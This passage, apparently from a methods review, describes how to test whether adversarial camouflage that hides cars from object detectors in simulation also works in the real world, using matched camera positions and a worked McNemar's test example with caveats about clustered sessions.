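A better test would use the same pattern, object and victim model in simulation and in the real world. The researchers would fix the list of patterns and camera positions in advance and publish every outcome. They would photograph the object from marked positions and render it from the same ones, as Yuan and Zhang did in their rebuilt scenes. *R-PGA* (2026) meets part of this standard, with photographs of a 1:24 scale model of an Audi taken in a manner "analogous to the digital domain dataset".

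In a more reliable test, researchers would record the plain object, the attack and a random pattern within minutes of each other at each position, avoiding the week's gap in the Peugeot test. They would repeat this on several days with at least three separate prints. That is unrealistic for a full car wrap but affordable for road signs, small stickers or model cars.

Matched positions also allow a more sensitive comparison. Suppose a detector finds the plain car at 100 positions in both the simulator and the real world. The researchers then add the camouflage and record whether it hides the car.

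| | Hidden in reality | Found in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden in the simulator | 52 | 18 | 70 |
| Found in the simulator | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

The success rate falls from 70% to 58%. McNemar's test asks whether a fall like this could be chance, and it uses only the positions where the two halves disagree. With b = 18 successes only in the simulator and c = 6 only in reality,

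$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{12^2}{24} = 6.$$

If disagreements were equally likely in both directions, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 6 would occur about 2% of the time. A test that ignored the matching and compared only the totals, 70 out of 100 and 58 out of 100, would give a probability of about 8%, and many researchers would dismiss the drop as chance.

McNemar's test assumes that the positions are independent, so it doesn't correct for similar photographs. Suppose the 100 positions come from five sessions of 20, and the success rate falls by 0, 5, 10, 15 and 30 points in the five sessions. The average loss is still 12 points, but the 95% interval based on the variation between sessions runs from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 26, so the apparent loss could be due to a single unusual session.

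The same caution applies to the best real data of this kind. In Stocco and colleagues' tests, ten attacked laps failed only in the simulator, and none failed only on the real track. If the laps were independent, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. But eight of the ten came from a single steering network, so the laps are far from independent.
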